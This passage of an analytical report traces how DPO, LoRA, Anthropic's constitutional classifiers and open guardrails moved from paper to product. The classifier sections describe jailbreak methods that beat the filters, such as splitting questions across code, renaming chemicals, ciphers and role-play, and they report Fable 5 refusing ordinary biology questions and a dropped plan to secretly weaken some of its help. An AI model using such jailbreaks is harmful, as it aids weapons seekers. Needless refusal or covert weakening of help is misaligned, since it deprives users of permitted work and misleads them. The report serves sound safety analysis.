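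The companies offering DPO mostly suggested using it for style. OpenAI recommended it for tasks where tone, style and creativity matter. Its example customer, Rogo AI, used DPO to help an assistant for financial analysts break complex questions into smaller ones, and accuracy on Rogo's own test rose from 75% to over 80%. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) describes customizing models to reflect a company's "proprietary knowledge, workflows, and brand". AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI using Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises an Amazon walkthrough that uses DPO to teach a model when to call outside tools. Google Cloud's guide describes learning subjective preferences and doesn't mention safety.

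Microsoft is a partial exception. In its December 2024 launch post, it stressed tone and style, and claimed that DPO helps reduce unintended bias. By July 2025, *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (Frame, 2025) was telling customers that they could match a model to their "style, preferences, or safety requirements". A developer guide (Microsoft, 2026) lists reducing harmful outputs among DPO's five best uses. However, the guide's sample data teaches the model that the capital of France is Paris, and the specific use cases named in Microsoft's main documentation are style, tone and cultural preferences.

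The research that made DPO popular contains little evidence about harmful outputs. The Stanford team trained one set of models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, 170,000 conversations each with a preferred and a rejected ending, but had GPT-4 judge only how helpful the answers were. Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider safety, including whether Zephyr produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice. Their closest measure was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Zephyr scored 57.4, against 56.3 for Mistral's own chat version of the same base model, but this difference is small and concerns honesty more than harm. *Camels in a Changing Climate* left the effect of DPO on refusals for further study.

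DPO may still be good at teaching refusals, and developers could get large safety gains from it with suitable data. But they adopted it before the papers behind it had measured any such gain, so safety results can't have persuaded them.

### Where DPO falls short of RLHF

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, DPO's formula can express any pattern of preferences that the usual reward model can. In practice, though, developers have a limited set of comparisons, and RLHF can make more use of them. Its reward model can score new answers that the language model learns to write during training, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. Standard DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset.

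The loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. It depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −2 and −5 give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1 did in the earlier example. A log-ratio of −2 means the preferred answer is about seven times less likely than it was before training. The probability that both answers lost has gone to other answers, which no one has compared and which could be worse than either.

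The first experiments nevertheless favoured DPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

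PPO is hard to get right, so the strength of these results depends on how good the PPO models were. For the dialogue test, the Stanford researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat an untrained base model. They instead compared DPO with a method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO roughly matched this substitute, which is a respectable result but does not show that DPO beats well-run PPO.

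The largest model tested had six billion parameters, so the paper also left open how well the method would work on larger ones. It did not settle whether a slight drop in performance late in the dialogue training was over-optimization, where a model gets better at the training objective while its answers get worse.

*Tulu 3* (2024) answered the question about size by applying DPO to a model with 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times the size of the largest in the original paper. TRL also added a variant called IPO, which the release notes in PyUp's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, `DPOTrainer` enhancements, automatic tags for `xxxTrainer`* recommend for generalisation. A new loss function is easy to swap in, so DPO's critics could fix parts of it without going back to PPO.

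Developers have also put reinforcement learning back into training, as a stage after DPO. Tulu 3 trains its models first to imitate good answers, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether answers are correct. Microsoft's documentation makes a similar division, with DPO for subjective qualities and reinforcement learning for subjects such as maths and physics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. DPO looks like a good replacement for PPO when the goal is to match people's tastes and the comparisons already exist, but a poor one when a model needs to learn by trial and error.

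### DPO in 2026 and its five milestones

DPO is still readily available in 2026. Hugging Face counts it among TRL's few stable methods. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists it as an option alongside supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* now uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI, however, is dropping DPO because it is closing its whole fine-tuning platform.

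It is much harder to tell how many people use DPO. TRL's download counts cover all of its methods together, and the cloud providers' guides don't include customer numbers. DPO has not become the default for customers who fine-tune a model. OpenAI's default was supervised fine-tuning, and customers had to choose DPO by name. DPO reached the default milestone only inside finished models such as Llama 3, whose users got the results of DPO without choosing it and mostly without knowing.

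| Milestone | Date and event | Lag from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | May 2023: *Direct Preference Optimization* | 0 months |
| Library | By 30 August 2023: DPO trainer in TRL | At most 3 months |
| First product | October 2023: Zephyr, the first widely used open model trained with DPO | 5 months |
| Default | April 2024: Llama 3's chat models, which combined DPO with other methods | 11 months |
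| Cloud | December 2024: preview on Microsoft Azure | 19 months |
| | July 2025: Amazon SageMaker AI, with no preview label | 26 months |

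## Low-rank adaptation: an efficiency method for comparison

Researchers at Microsoft published low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper way to fine-tune models, in June 2021, along with working code. It was widely adopted only in early 2023, once the public had image and language models worth adapting. Cloud providers began offering it, or a very similar method, later that year. Even a technique that saves its users money can therefore take almost two years to come into wide use.

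### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the grid. LoRA leaves the original grid, W₀, alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows but only r columns, and A has only r rows but k columns, where r is called the rank. Multiplying these two thin matrices gives a matrix BA the same size as W₀. At rank 1, BA works like a multiplication table, in which each entry is the product of one number from the side and one from the top. At higher ranks, BA is the sum of r such tables, which allows more complicated corrections.

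For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning trains all 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, so LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.39% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

The method works only if a simple correction is good enough. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suspected that it would be, and in *LoRA* they tested the idea on models up to the size of GPT-3. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, compared with 12,288 for a full-rank correction. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the small model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning score came from earlier work by other researchers, so LoRA's lead may not mean much, but LoRA was clearly competitive while training 0.3 million weights instead of 125 million.

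Training software normally stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and LoRA avoids this for the weights it freezes. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing 100 customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the original model, instead of 35 terabytes.

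LoRA also doesn't slow down the finished model, because developers can add BA to W₀ once and then run the model as usual. In Hu and colleagues' tests, an older method that inserts small extra layers called adapters made GPT-2 20–30% slower on short, single requests.

### How QLoRA saves more memory

With LoRA, the frozen weights still have to fit in memory. A model with 65 billion parameters takes up about 130 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, too much for any single graphics chip available to most researchers in 2023. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, or roughly 33 gigabytes in total, and trained LoRA's added weights at 16 bits. Fine-tuning the model this way took less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional chip, compared with more than 780 gigabytes for ordinary fine-tuning.

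Four bits can represent only 16 values. Most weights are close to zero, so QLoRA spaces its 16 values more closely there than at the extremes. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it calculates with them. QLoRA also compresses the scaling constants needed for that conversion, which saves about another 3 gigabytes on the largest model.

QLoRA uses a slightly different form of LoRA from the 2021 original. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which help the model relate words to each other, and standard practice was to adapt just two kinds of these. When Dettmers and colleagues tried this on a seven-billion-parameter model, it performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They closed the gap by adding LoRA weights to every layer.

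The QLoRA paper's best model, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a test graded by GPT-4, after 24 hours of training on one chip. The paper also warns that such chatbot tests are not trustworthy, so the result is better evidence of how little computing the training needed than of the model's quality. Google Cloud's *LoRA and QLoRA recommendations for LLMs* puts QLoRA's peak memory use about 75% below LoRA's, but describes LoRA as about 66% faster and up to 40% cheaper. QLoRA is therefore mainly for people who couldn't otherwise fit the model on their hardware.

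### From Microsoft's code to Alpaca-LoRA

Microsoft's code was available almost immediately. Its repository dates from 18 June 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But users had to edit their model's code themselves to swap in LoRA versions of its layers. Hugging Face's PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) library made this easier. Its repository dates from 25 November 2022, also according to Ecosyste.ms, and Hu and colleagues note that the library supported LoRA by February 2023.

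LoRA use first surged in image generation. Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text, appeared in 2022, and independent developers led by Simo Ryu worked out how to apply LoRA to it. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) reported in February that Hugging Face had since released its own scripts for this.

Language models followed within weeks. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It restricted access to the weights, but they leaked on 3 March. On 13 March, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) introduced a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The first commit to *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), Eric Wang's project to reproduce Alpaca with LoRA, has the same date. The project used PEFT and could train its model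 in under five hours on a single consumer graphics card. Cheaper fine-tuning also made it cheaper to weaken a model's safety training.

QLoRA came out in May 2023, and its inventors built it into Hugging Face's software from the start. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) reports that it quickly became a standard technique among LLaMA users.

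By 2026, a developer choosing a training library could more or less assume that it supported LoRA. When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0, it compared nine post-training libraries. Eight supported LoRA and five supported QLoRA, versus five for DPO. The one that didn't support LoRA was PipelineRL, which its developers built for maximum speed. Hugging Face chose the libraries and left out tools built on TRL, so these counts are not shares of the whole market.

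### How LoRA became a cloud default

Google was offering a method closely related to LoRA by July 2023. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes a service that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights on a few hundred examples from the customer. It never mentions LoRA and links to a 2019 paper on adapter layers, so Google may have been using that older method.

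Azure's fine-tuning service uses LoRA, but it isn't certain when it started doing so. *Fine Tuning* (Frame, 2023) reports that Microsoft opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in public preview on 16 October 2023. Seven months later, Yan (2024) asked on Microsoft's forum which method the service used (*What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API for gpt-3.5*), and a Microsoft moderator replied that it was LoRA. Microsoft now states this in its documentation. Azure probably used LoRA from the launch, since it would have been odd for Microsoft to switch methods during the preview without announcing it.

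Amazon's adoption of LoRA is harder to date. By July 2025, AWS let customers choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning for its Nova models, but it may have offered a managed LoRA service for other models before that.

Cloud providers have a strong reason to prefer LoRA. According to Google's white paper, its service keeps one frozen model running and loads each customer's small set of weights when a request comes in, so many customers can share the same machines. With full fine-tuning, each customer needs a complete copy of the model. AWS passes this difference on to its customers, who can use a customised Nova model on demand only if they trained it with a parameter-efficient method. Those who trained the whole model have to reserve capacity.

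Providers often choose the fine-tuning method for the customer. Azure applies LoRA without customers asking for it. Amazon's Bedrock service automatically picks a parameter-efficient method for Nova, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, a repost of an Amazon guide. Customers of Gemini 1.0 Pro got the smallest adapter size unless they specified another, according to Google Cloud's *Tuning API*. For open models such as Llama, by contrast, Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning, according to its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, which notes that full fine-tuning can produce better quality.

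LoRA became a default because it saved money for the companies that set the default. A safety check usually costs the provider money, so the provider doesn't have the same incentive to make it a default.

### Was LoRA waiting for a good model?

LoRA may have been of little use until people could get the weights of a capable model. When Stanford CRFM released Alpaca, it complained that academics had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's. LoRA had been public for 21 months by then, and someone had started applying it to LLaMA ten days after that model leaked.

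A Google researcher made this argument in an internal memo that leaked in May 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, while saying they disagreed with it. According to the memo, the booms in open image models and open language models both began once people had cheap fine-tuning and a good enough model. The memo is one employee's opinion, but the dates fit this claim well.

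Open weights alone don't explain why LoRA took off, because open language models existed before LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions two, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, and neither set off anything like the LLaMA boom. LoRA must also have needed a model good enough to be worth adapting and small enough to run at home. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-NeoX-20B takes up about 40 gigabytes, while the smallest LLaMA takes up about 14 and fits on a high-end gaming card.

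Convenient software probably helped LoRA spread. PEFT added LoRA only weeks before the leak, and Alpaca-LoRA relied on PEFT. But Stable Diffusion is evidence that adoption didn't depend on such software. People who wanted to adapt that model wrote their own LoRA code before Hugging Face released its scripts.

Google is harder to explain. It had excellent language models, yet the memo called LoRA "underexploited inside Google". Having a model worth adapting was evidently not enough, perhaps because Google had its own data centres and felt less need to economise. Microsoft may have moved faster. Microsoft's *Weizhu Chen*, a profile of one of LoRA's inventors, credits the method with powering "numerous Microsoft products", but gives no dates. If some of those products came out in 2021 or 2022, LoRA reached products much sooner than its public history suggests. That would still fit the explanation,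 since Microsoft had access to GPT-3 when almost nobody else did.

LoRA's merits explain why it succeeded over its rivals better than they explain the timing of its success. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) compares 30 methods for fine-tuning a model efficiently, from papers published between February 2019 and February 2023. All of them could have benefited from LLaMA, and by the end of March a new rival, LLaMA-Adapter, could be used to fine-tune it in an hour. LoRA had the advantage of not slowing down the finished model. It also produced small files that people could share without passing on Meta's weights, which mattered because the weights had leaked and Meta's licence restricted their use.

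The same thing can happen to safety techniques. RLHF's adoption depended on language models good enough to benefit from it, and a check on customers' fine-tuning data has no use until somebody sells fine-tuning. Counting only from the paper's publication makes such a technique look neglected when it may not have been usable yet. It is better to measure from both the paper's publication and the complement's arrival.

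This reasoning can also become an excuse for slow adoption, because something relevant has nearly always happened shortly before a technique takes off, and anyone can call it the missing complement in hindsight. The explanation is more convincing for LoRA because the same pattern appeared twice, with images and then with text. Researchers can test this kind of explanation for a safety technique that is not yet widely used by naming the missing complement in advance and seeing whether adoption follows when it arrives.

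### The five milestones

The table gives lags from the publication of LoRA's paper and from the LLaMA leak on 3 March 2023. The lags from the leak are the better baseline for safety techniques, because they show how fast LoRA spread through the usual channels once people had a reason to use it.

| Milestone | Date and event | Lag from June 2021 | Lag from the LLaMA leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | June 2021: *LoRA*, with Microsoft's own code | 0 months | – |
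| Library | By February 2023: LoRA in Hugging Face's PEFT | At most 20 months | Shortly before the leak |
| First product | By March 2023: Alpaca-LoRA, a freely available chat model | At most 21 months | 10 days |
| Cloud | By July 2023: adapter tuning on Google's Vertex AI, possibly by an older method | At most 25 months | At most 4 months |
| | October 2023: preview of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning on Azure, probably with LoRA | 28 months | 7 months |
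| Default | By May 2024: Azure confirms that it uses LoRA for customers' fine-tuning | At most 35 months | At most 14 months |

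## Constitutional classifiers: from paper to product in months

Unlike LoRA, constitutional classifiers cost money to run and block some requests from paying customers. Anthropic nevertheless deployed them on Claude Opus 4 about four months after publishing the method. The company had promised not to release models above a certain capability level without stronger protection, and by spring 2025 it had a model that might be above that level.

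The classifiers mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get a model to answer nearly any dangerous question in a subject. Building a chemical or biological weapon takes many difficult steps, so an amateur would need detailed, reliable help dozens of times. A jailbreak that keeps working would therefore be far more useful to them than one leaked answer.

### How the first version works

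The method starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In the chemical weapons example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. The researchers use these rules to produce training data for filters, unlike in Constitutional AI.

A model without safety training wrote requests covering both parts of the list, along with answers to them. Software then multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generated new attacks. The researchers added harmless requests so that the filters would also learn to recognize ordinary use, then fine-tuned two language models on the results.

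The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore watch an answer appear as usual instead of waiting for a check at the end.

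For an answer of T tokens, let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training the output classifier reduces

loss = λL + Σ BCE( y, p(t₁ … tₖ) ), summed over k = 1 to T

where p(t₁ … tₖ) is the estimate after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If an answer is harmful and the classifier puts the chance of that at 90% after 20 tokens, that position adds 0.11 to the loss. At 10% it adds 2.30. L is the usual error in predicting the next token, which the researchers kept, with weight λ, to limit overfitting. Because every position counts, the classifier does best by recognising a harmful answer early.

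Catching harmful output early matters because nobody can take back text a user has already seen. During testing, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the success to this bug.

### The tests of early 2025

Anthropic first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company couldn't have sold it.

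The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of 3 February, reports tests of this second system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. The system used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. This was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that Anthropic found was not statistically significant.

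The 86% also needs careful interpretation because Sharma and colleagues had already discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training, leaving unusually effective attacks. With only its own safety training, Claude let through about 14% of a sample of prompts from the human testers. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

Anthropic also opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February, with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got past all eight in the first five days. By the end, 339 people had got past at least the first question and four had got past all eight, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*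 (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. They had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

### How a capability threshold set the date

By October 2024, three months before the paper, Anthropic had tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it must have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and against theft of its weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the requirement also applies when the company hasn't yet shown that a model is far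 enough below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, but the Opus 4 score had a margin of error of 13 points either way. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised scores by a factor of only 1.7.

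Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 under that standard in May 2025, with constitutional classifiers as the central protection against misuse. It released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, which relied on training the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary and dates the preparations to after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model.

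Normally a company can ship its product and add a costly filter later, or never. Under this policy, late classifiers would have delayed Opus 4, the flagship model, so the people who wanted to sell it also had a reason to want the classifiers finished.

Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own compliance and could have read a score of 2.53 as a pass, so the rule worked only because the company was willing to apply it cautiously. Anthropic also had a head start because it had invented the method. Outsiders were already attacking the prototype in 2024, so the four months leave out much of the development.

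The threshold also explains the narrow coverage. At first, the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, even though the public challenge had been about chemical ones. The production classifiers were also smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic set a lower target for false alarms. Anthropic warned that these changes might make the classifiers less robust. The product used the published method, but the published test results came from other versions of the classifiers.

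### Who was covered

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the same standard, and has since required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. Anthropic also lets some customers work without the classifiers. In February 2026, one life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. The version of Claude for US government staff with security clearances didn't require the classifiers.

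Outsiders couldn't see a bigger gap in coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, although they were on by default for customers throughout. About 50,000 people had access to the feedback platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

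### The version of January 2026

The first version was vulnerable because its two classifiers worked separately. An attacker could split a forbidden question across several functions in a long piece of code and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer appeared to be about cooking when a classifier checked it without the question.

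Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but it cost 50% more than the earlier system. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which checks everything and sends anything suspicious to the exchange classifier. Only the exchange classifier can refuse, so a false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing time and the user never notices.

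In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. These are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ( w · a + b )

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

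A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also checks it. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The combination beats either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The average cost of checking an exchange is

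cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

Suppose the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the version without a probe, the first stage used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of it from the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Almost all of the reduction comes from cutting the first stage's compute to nearly zero.

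Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The table restates their rates per million.

| System | Computing cost, with the earlier system as 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
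| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute on Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original. It also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the small sample of early 2025. The paper's table gives 0.073% for the earlier type of system, so most of the improvement came before the probe. The probe system refused somewhat more harmless queries than the two versions just before it.

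The evidence on robustness is also thinner than the table suggests. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If they had found two, the rate would have been 10.1 per million, higher than the rate for the version without a probe. Human testing may also understate the danger. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons across three generations of its production biology classifiers. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans had weeks or months.

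### When did the probe start blocking answers?

Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, new software normally processes real traffic without affecting what users see. Anthropic's summary calls the same test "one month of deployment", which makes it sound as though the system was already refusing requests. The technical description is more reliable, so January 2026 marks a paper and a successful trial rather than a product release.

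There is no firm date for the start of live blocking. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it had changed its classifiers repeatedly to make them cheaper and more robust. Those changes could have included a switch to probes, but the statement doesn't confirm it. By April 2026, probes were among the safeguards on Claude Mythos Preview, a model for vetted cybersecurity partners, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. Those probes monitored misuse, which doesn't necessarily involve blocking.

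### Comparable classifiers at other companies

OpenAI had a similar filter by 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite two OpenAI documents from that year that describe a two-tier system in which a fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology and a second, which uses more compute, checks only what the first passes on. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic, but it also saves compute by limiting what reaches the second stage. OpenAI's filter must have appeared within months of Anthropic's, or before it.

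The approach was still unusual in May 2025, when Anthropic wrote that systems with such classifiers were "not the standard approach". In February 2026, it said that publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most current models without classifiers. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and its statements don't show what Google runs on Gemini or how much of OpenAI's traffic is protected in late 2026. Claude users on Google's cloud do get Anthropic's classifiers, because Anthropic applies them wherever other companies host its models.

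Anthropic's own classifiers now cover much more than they did in 2025. In June 2026 it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, 2026). The 5.1 models, released in September, keep this arrangement (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for offensive hacking, much of biology, some work on building advanced AI, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. In most of these areas, if a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, a weaker Claude model answers it. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

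### Complaints about over-blocking

Users quickly found that Fable 5 would not discuss some ordinary biology. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, which retells a report by The Verge, lists declined questions about what causes hay fever and how asthma medicine works. Fable 5 did explain what cancer and DNA are, and the weaker model usually gave accurate answers to the questions Fable 5 declined.

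Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries sent to a fallback model by about 85% in its tests. Professional biologists still can't rely on Fable 5, since questions about virology, toxicology and drug design continue to go to the fallback model.

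Cybersecurity safeguards, by contrast, became stricter. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the new models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access, trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored the model on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but argues that the reported technique had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked.

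Another complaint was that Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's help with some AI development work. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong reaction, and users now see when a classifier has moved them to another model.

These episodes show that the rate of 500 refusals per million is a poor guide to the technique in general. That rate was for one constitution and one set of thresholds on Sonnet 4.5. With a broader constitution, the same kind of classifier blocked a request to explain hay fever. Because the filters sit outside the model, Anthropic could tighten one in under three weeks and loosen another within two months without retraining Fable 5.

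### Why there is no standard open-source version

Developers can download other safety classifiers, but no open-source library has made constitutional classifiers a standard component. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions and training method, although they left out some details to protect the system.

The training data is probably harder to share. A good training set for a bioweapons filter contains realistic requests for help with bioweapons, detailed answers and working jailbreaks, so releasing it would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Releasing only the finished classifier would be safer, but attackers could then test jailbreaks against it, unobserved, on their own machines until one worked.

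Maintenance is another obstacle. Anthropic pays testers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and retrains its classifiers in response. It has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025. A volunteer project can publish code once but would struggle to pay for continued testing and retraining. The probe is also specific to the model whose activations it reads, so each new model needs its own.

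Finally, few users of open-source tools have a reason to install a classifier. Someone running an open-weight model privately can delete any filter, and a company building a customer service bot has made no promise about biological weapons. Nearly all of a classifier's benefit goes to people other than the installer, which is not true of LoRA.

### The five milestones

| Milestone | Date and event | Lag from January 2025 |
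|---|---|---|
| First paper | January 2025: *Constitutional Classifiers*, announced on 3 February | 0 months |
| First product | May 2025: Claude Opus 4, for biological weapons only | 4 months |
| Default | May 2025: on for ordinary Opus 4 customers, who need Anthropic's approval for an exemption | 4 months |
| Cloud | May 2025: included with Opus 4 on other companies' platforms, but not as a separate service | 4 months |
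| Library | No standard open-source version by December 2026 | More than 22 months |

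## Open-source guardrails: available early, used by choice

Developers have been able to download some guardrails since 2023, although Anthropic has not released its constitutional classifiers. NVIDIA published a paper on NeMo Guardrails, a library that runs checks around a language model, in October 2023. Meta followed in December with Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The paper, code and weights for such tools often come out on the same day, so the lag between publication and first adoption is close to zero. Three years later, developers who run open models generally still have to choose and install a guardrail themselves.

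### Classifiers that label text

A safety classifier takes text and returns a label. Ollama's *Llama Guard 3* gives the example of a user who asks how to go to the zoo and steal a llama. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the software first puts the request into a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. Llama Guard then returns either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories the text violates. For the llama request, it returns "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes. The developer can check the chatbot's answer in the same way before the user sees it.

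Llama Guard only outputs a label. It doesn't refuse the request or stop the chatbot from answering, so the developer has to write code that reads the label and acts on it.

Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also use predefined categories, according to *RePolicy* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy that the developer writes. According to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the model's standing instructions, and the model reasons about the text before ending its reply with a verdict of "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A developer could allow the llama question in a game about zoo heists and forbid it in a homework helper without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when label quality matters more than speed, and leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions.

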